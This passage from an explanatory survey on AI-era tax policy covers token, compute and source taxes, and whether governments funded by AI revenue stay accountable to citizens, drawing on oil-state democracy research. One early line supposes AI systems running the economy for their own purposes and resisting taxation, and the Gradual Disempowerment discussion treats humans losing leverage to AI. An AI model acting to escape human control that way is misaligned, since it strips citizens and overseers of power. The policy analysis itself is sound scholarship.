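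In the first year, the 11 percent tax raises about 2.6 times as much as the 4 percent tax. But it slows the growth of AI capital to about 7 percent a year, compared with 15 percent under the lower rate, so after about 14 years the lower tax raises more.

Weinzierl asks why AI systems that run the economy for their own purposes would let humans tax them at all. The model assumes that the government can collect the taxes. If people remain in charge, he thinks capital taxes would be an ordinary tool, since most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits. He also thinks losing some investment would matter little in a very rich society.

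### Compute, token and digital services taxes

Korinek and Lockwood judge most proposals for AI taxes by whether the tax falls on final use or on production. They would tax AI services that households buy and exempt those that firms use to make something else, for the same reason that Diamond and Mirrlees opposed taxes on equipment. A compute tax, which falls on owning or running AI hardware, discourages investment, so they would mostly save it for an economy in which AI owns the capital. A token tax falls on AI usage, usually measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. They consider it suitable now if it covers only final use, and they say the same of digital services taxes, which take a percentage of fees or sales.

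A household that pays for a chatbot would pay the token tax. A law firm that uses the same model to draft contracts would not, but its private clients would pay consumption tax on their legal bills, which include the cost of the AI. Exempting business use avoids taxing the same service twice, but it also means a firm that replaces its clerks with AI pays no token tax. Irwin and colleagues accept the exemption, even though they present token taxes as a kind of robot tax. With the exemption, a token tax does little more than raise the VAT rate on one product.

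Several Americans proposed AI taxes in 2025 and 2026, as Wossnig recounts:

- The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on AI providers for every token.
- Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan to fund retraining and other help for workers.
- Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed adding 10 percent to token charges, close to the employer's payroll tax rate, and reserving the money for displaced workers.
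- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the idea of a 3 percent levy on revenue from model usage.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that data centers use.

All five were still proposals when Wossnig described them in June 2026. The charges on providers would also fall on firms that use AI in production unless Congress exempted business use. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing AI used in production. An energy tax has the same drawback, although it can make the economy more efficient where it corrects for pollution.

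Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, points out that AI companies write the software that divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the number of tokens without changing the service. He also says that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that pace, a fixed charge that starts at 10 percent of the price would be 20 times the price a year later. Taxing a percentage of the customer's bill, as Weinberg and Irwin and colleagues propose, would mostly avoid both problems. But revenue would fall along with prices unless usage grew just as fast, and a company that sells AI bundled with other software could reduce its tax by assigning a low price to the AI.

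Friedman and the defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey also argue that customers would switch to foreign models, which is a strong objection to a tax on domestic providers. Irwin and colleagues would instead tax usage where the customer is, so foreign and domestic providers would pay the same. This would also bring revenue to countries without large AI companies.

Enforcement would be difficult. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the token counts that AI companies report. If that failed, tax authorities would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. They concede that only the inspections would work today. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own hardware receives no bill to tax, so Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to help find such firms. Luckey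 objects to this kind of monitoring.

Even a well-enforced token tax may not raise much in the long run. Growiec and colleagues rank it as the least effective of the policies they survey for reducing inequality. They expect AI software to become so abundant that its share of income shrinks toward zero, while chips and robots remain scarce and earn most of the income. Wossnig instead assumes that competition will drive down the return on hardware while the owners of the best models keep charging a premium. Governments should tax hardware if Growiec and colleagues are right, but a compute tax would miss most of the profit if Wossnig is. The leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026, so recent accounts cannot show which view is correct.

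### Countries that import AI

Most countries buy their AI from American or Chinese companies, whose owners spend their profits elsewhere, so a local consumption tax does not reach those profits. Wossnig simulates such a country, using Britain as the example. In the simulation, AI companies charge a premium equal to a quarter of the value added in office and other cognitive work, or about 13 percent of national output. Local firms pay it as a license fee and deduct it from their taxable profits, so corporate tax collects almost nothing. Wossnig chose the size of the premium as an illustration, but the ranking of the taxes stayed the same with larger and smaller premiums.

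| Tax in the importing country | Revenue, share of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on license fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The last two are taxes at source, which a country collects before the income reaches its foreign owner. They bring in more than twice as much as the robot tax. They also leave the foreign companies with less money to buy up the country's businesses, but that effect depends on the companies reinvesting locally. If they instead spend all their profits on goods to ship home, they end up owning none of the capital, but the country's output is about a quarter lower because less money goes into local investment.

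A tax at source loses revenue when companies move profits abroad on paper, though not when they move servers. With several of these taxes in force, revenue falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output if the AI company can easily book its fees in a tax haven. The levy on AI revenue covers business use, unlike the token tax that Korinek and Lockwood support. If AI companies respond by offering less, output settles at about four fifths of its untaxed level. Tax treaties also commonly cap taxes on outgoing license fees well below 30 percent.

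The United States has treated digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated several countries with such taxes, including France and Britain, and approved tariffs of 25 percent, which it then suspended. Canada has since repealed its tax and India has dropped a similar levy. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist this pressure better than one alone, citing the data protection and AI laws that the EU passed despite American opposition. Wossnig describes how a government could instead support freely available models that compete with the American ones. That would lower the license fees without provoking tariffs, but it would leave the government no AI profits to tax.

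## Whether governments that do not need wage taxes still answer to citizens

A government that taxes millions of workers needs most of them to keep working and paying. If it could raise the same money from a few AI companies, it might have less reason to listen to everyone else. This worry rests on the fiscal contract, the idea that rulers grant representation and services in exchange for taxes that citizens could withhold.

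Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, asked who gains most from such a bargain. In their model, a government that needs revenue defers to the people it wants to tax so that they pay more willingly, and it may concede more to those whose assets are mobile. Suppose a king taxes a farmer and a merchant, who each own 100, at 30 percent. The farmer can't move his land, so the king collects 30 from him regardless of policy. The merchant dislikes the king's war and ships 60 abroad, so the king collects only 12 from him. If ending the war would bring those assets back, the king would regain 18 in revenue, which gives him a reason to consult the merchant. He loses no revenue by ignoring the farmer, who may hate the war just as much.

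European history was similarly uneven. England's Parliament strengthened its control over taxation in 1688, when it offered the crown to William and Mary, but at first this mostly benefited large taxpayers and other elites. In Russia, which had few powerful merchants, the state gave landowners power over the peasants and took its taxes by force.

Most wage earners today are closer to the farmer than to the merchant, because employers deduct their income tax before paying them and few can move abroad to avoid it. If Bates and Lien are right, wage earners already have little leverage as individual taxpayers. They have more as a group, because they can strike and vote, and because a government that wants more revenue from them has to help them become more productive.

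### The argument about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states' dependence on their citizens may have done more than elections to keep governments in line with what people want. States needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, so they built schools and extended political rights. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, a state gains less from educating its people and loses less by taking away their freedoms.

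Redistribution could further weaken governments' accountability to citizens. A government that supports its population out of AI profits can threaten to stop the payments, while the people who receive them have no taxes to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to fix the economy makes people more dependent on the state just as the state needs them less.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, that governments and companies invest in people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a government that earns nothing from an educated workforce has little financial reason to pay for them.

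Drago and Laine base their argument on the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its population. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent in the average OECD country in 2022, and Drago and Laine would treat a rise toward oil-state levels as a sign that what they call the "intelligence curse" had begun. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out, which gives even a rentier state a reason to develop other industries.

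In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine describe culture and institutions as strong forces but expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run. They support this with examples from military history. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and power became concentrated. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies, and economic inequality fell.

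### Oil and democracy

Oil states are the best available test of whether governments that don't need their citizens' money become less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to compare each country's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale with its oil exports five years earlier. He controlled for income, previous democracy score, the size of the Muslim population and OECD membership. A country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

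Ross then tested whether low taxes explained the result. If oil harms democracy because it replaces taxes, its estimated effect should shrink once the calculation includes taxes' share of government revenue. It shrank by 17 percent, so most of the effect must have other causes. Oil also pays for patronage and armies, but Ross found only limited support for either explanation. The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect.

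This test has a more basic limitation as evidence about AI, because Ross counted taxes on company profits and goods along with taxes on personal income. A government that relied on corporate tax from AI companies would have looked like any other tax-funded government in his data. His result cannot show what happens when a state replaces wage taxes with corporate taxes.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, a 2009 working paper that became a journal article in 2011, Haber and Menaldo disputed the claim that dependence on natural resources undermines democracy. Because oil states may differ from other countries in many ways unrelated to oil, Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found no sign that growing dependence on resources undermined democracy. In their graphs of 53 resource-dependent countries, more resource income went with less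 democracy in eight countries and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the effect of oil had changed. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

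Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Many oil states also became more democratic in those years, even as they fell behind the rest of the world. This is why Haber and Menaldo did not find that oil hindered democracy when they compared each country with its own past.

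The reply is convincing on the timing, though Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalization caused the change. The effect is also modest, as they estimate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984.

Neither side's data suggest that oil money destroys established democracies. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies. Ross found that a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on his scale if average income there was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it should help existing dictators more than it endangers rich democracies.

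### Do taxes make people demand more?

Experiments can test one part of the fiscal contract more directly, by measuring whether people demand more from a government that taxes them. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) reports the largest real-world test, in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors door to door in some of 356 neighborhoods, chosen at random. Most residents had never paid a formal tax. In the taxed neighborhoods, 11.6 percent of owners paid property tax, compared with 0.1 percent in the others. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, a relative increase of 31 percent.

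Participation rose even though nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighborhoods paid nothing. Being asked for money, or seeing that the government could ask, may matter as much as paying. This would help explain why a British tax on tea that raised little money contributed to the American Revolution.

*Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) reports an experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 people in the Indonesian district of Blora. Paler led some of them to think of the district's budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the politicians in office. When Paler also gave people information about how the government spent the money, those in the windfall group became more concerned about misuse, and the gap between the groups narrowed.

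In 2021, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found even less difference when they compared taxes with oil revenue and foreign aid in six experiments in Ghana and Uganda. People were about as willing to hold leaders to account for oil and aid money as for taxes. They may have regarded all public money as their own.

Together, the experiments suggest that taxation can prompt people to make demands, but that people also make demands about money they never paid. All three teams studied how citizens behave, while Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about how governments behave. A government that no longer needed to respond to its citizens could ignore their demands, even if they demanded as much as before.

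### Who gains leverage when AI companies pay

Oil states usually own their oil, whereas private companies own most AI. A world of AI profits would therefore look more like the oil industry before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the money. Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil held back democracy in that period. If the comparison holds, an AI boom would not by itself free governments from outside pressure, but the pressure might come from companies instead of citizens.

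Bates and Lien also wrote that a government's need for revenue can give particular parts of the private sector control over public policy. If five AI companies each paid a tenth of a government's revenue, any one of them could threaten to leave and take that tenth away. Millions of wage earners would have to act together to make the same threat. This is an inference from their model, because no government yet depends on AI companies that much.

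Philip Trammell expects investors' threats to move capital away from higher taxes to become more credible. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, his 2025 essay with Dwarkesh Patel, describes an investor who owns equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At 100 percent, which might be possible with robots that build robots, this takes no more than a year. Factories that need no workers could also be built almost anywhere.

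Taxing AI where customers use it would weaken this threat because customers are harder to move than data centers. A company could still threaten to withdraw its service. This would be serious for a country whose hospitals and offices depended on one foreign company's models, though the company would also lose its customers there.

Citizens keep some leverage over the companies too. Stephen Holmes, a law professor, points out in *The AI curse* (2026) that data centers need land, water, electricity and local permission. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their area. But this leverage lasts only while companies need local permission, and Holmes notes that a government could override local objections by seizing land or taking planning powers away from towns.

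### Power that does not come from taxes

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine warn that few countries could copy Norway, because few are as democratic or well run. That warning is fair for the world as a whole, but many of the countries likely to earn large AI revenues first already have elections, courts and a free press, so they resemble Norway before its oil more than they resemble a typical oil state.

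Even autocrats sometimes spend oil money on their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar oil income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, which gave Omanis leverage even though they paid little tax.

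Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to weaken the leverage citizens have because governments rely on soldiers and police. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government has to avoid angering the families they come from. A government using automated weapons would not face such refusals, and better surveillance could let it stop protests before they grew. These changes would threaten citizens' power even if every worker kept a job and paid tax. They may therefore be a greater danger to democracy than the loss of wage taxes, although the two together would free a government from its citizens more than either would alone.

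Voters can keep their influence after they stop earning wages, as retired people do. Dynan and colleagues note that Social Security and Medicare in the United States have political protection that other federal benefits lack. They attribute this partly to a widespread belief that retirees earned these benefits by working and paying in. A universal income for people who had never worked might not have the same protection, even if its recipients had as many votes.

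Trammell and Patel argue that democracy could survive full automation if people deliberately designed institutions to protect it. They compare this to physical fitness, which people once got from work and now have to get at the gym. They also suggest that groups can have power because they can do damage, not only because the economy needs them. The ability to do damage is a poor foundation for democracy, since a government could respond to the threat with more surveillance and force.

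### Comparing taxes by political leverage

A government's choice among the taxes in the previous section would also determine whom it has to keep satisfied. The table uses the logic of the fiscal contract to infer who would have leverage over the government under each option. These inferences are not experimental findings.

| Source of revenue | Who pays | How they could withhold it | How visible it is to citizens |
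|---|---|---|---|
| Wage taxes | Most workers | Strike, work less or work off the books | High, on every payslip |
| Consumption tax | Everyone who buys things | Buy less or buy from untaxed sellers | High on a US receipt, lower where prices include it |
| Corporate tax | Companies | Move profits or new investment abroad | Low |
| Compute tax | Owners of AI hardware | Build data centers elsewhere | Low |
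| State-held investment fund | Companies, through dividends | Pay out less or keep profits in firms the fund does not own | Low, unless the fund pays citizens directly |
| Shares in individual accounts | Account holders, if the government taxes their dividends | Sell the shares or vote against the tax | High, on every statement |

Consumption taxes make the government rely on the most people for revenue while most people still earn wages, but that advantage fades if wages disappear. Suppose the government pays a household 100 a month and the household pays 20 of it back in sales tax. If the household stopped spending, the government would lose 20 in tax, but it could stop the payment and save 100. The government would therefore not need the household's money, although paying the tax would still remind people that they fund public services, which may encourage them to take part in politics.

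When governments rely on corporate and compute taxes instead of wage taxes, they bargain over revenue more with companies, and most citizens no longer take part. A compute tax has especially few payers because only a small number of companies own large data centers. Data centers are hard to move once built, so their owners have the most leverage before construction, when governments compete to attract them.

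A government that owns shares in companies receives dividends without taxing anyone. Dynan and colleagues see several advantages in public ownership over a higher tax on capital. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling public shares would face greater political and legal obstacles. That difference matters more if the owners of AI gain political power along with their wealth. Companies also work hard to reduce their taxes so they can pay their shareholders more, and a government that owned shares would benefit from that effort.

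Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital itself would spread real power as well as income. They want to spread ownership because they think democracy can survive, though not by default. They dispute the prediction that ordinary people will lose political power once they lose economic power, which they attribute to others. Dynan and colleagues mistakenly quote their essay as making that prediction.

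If the government owns company shares through a sovereign wealth fund, it receives a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work or consent. Oil-producing governments were in a similar position after they nationalized the industry in the 1970s, which is when the oil curse appeared. A fund meant to protect citizens from a few rich owners could therefore create the rentier state that Drago and Laine fear. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can prevent this, but Dynan and colleagues warn that rules against political interference in a fund could erode over time.

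Putting the shares in individual accounts would avoid much of that risk. The government would have to tax account holders to get the income, so citizens would again have taxes to withhold. But Dynan and colleagues point out that people who can sell their shares may make bad decisions and lose them. If the government bans sales and manages the investments itself, people keep their claims but have little control. Broad index funds would also spread income more than power, because the fund manager usually casts the shareholder votes.

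Waiting is politically risky under any of these plans, because if the gains from AI go mostly to a few owners, those owners may be able to block redistribution by the time the pattern is clear. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could start buying shares in small amounts now, or pass a law that starts the purchases automatically once the capital share of income rises above a set level. A later Congress could repeal such a law, but it would have to do so openly.
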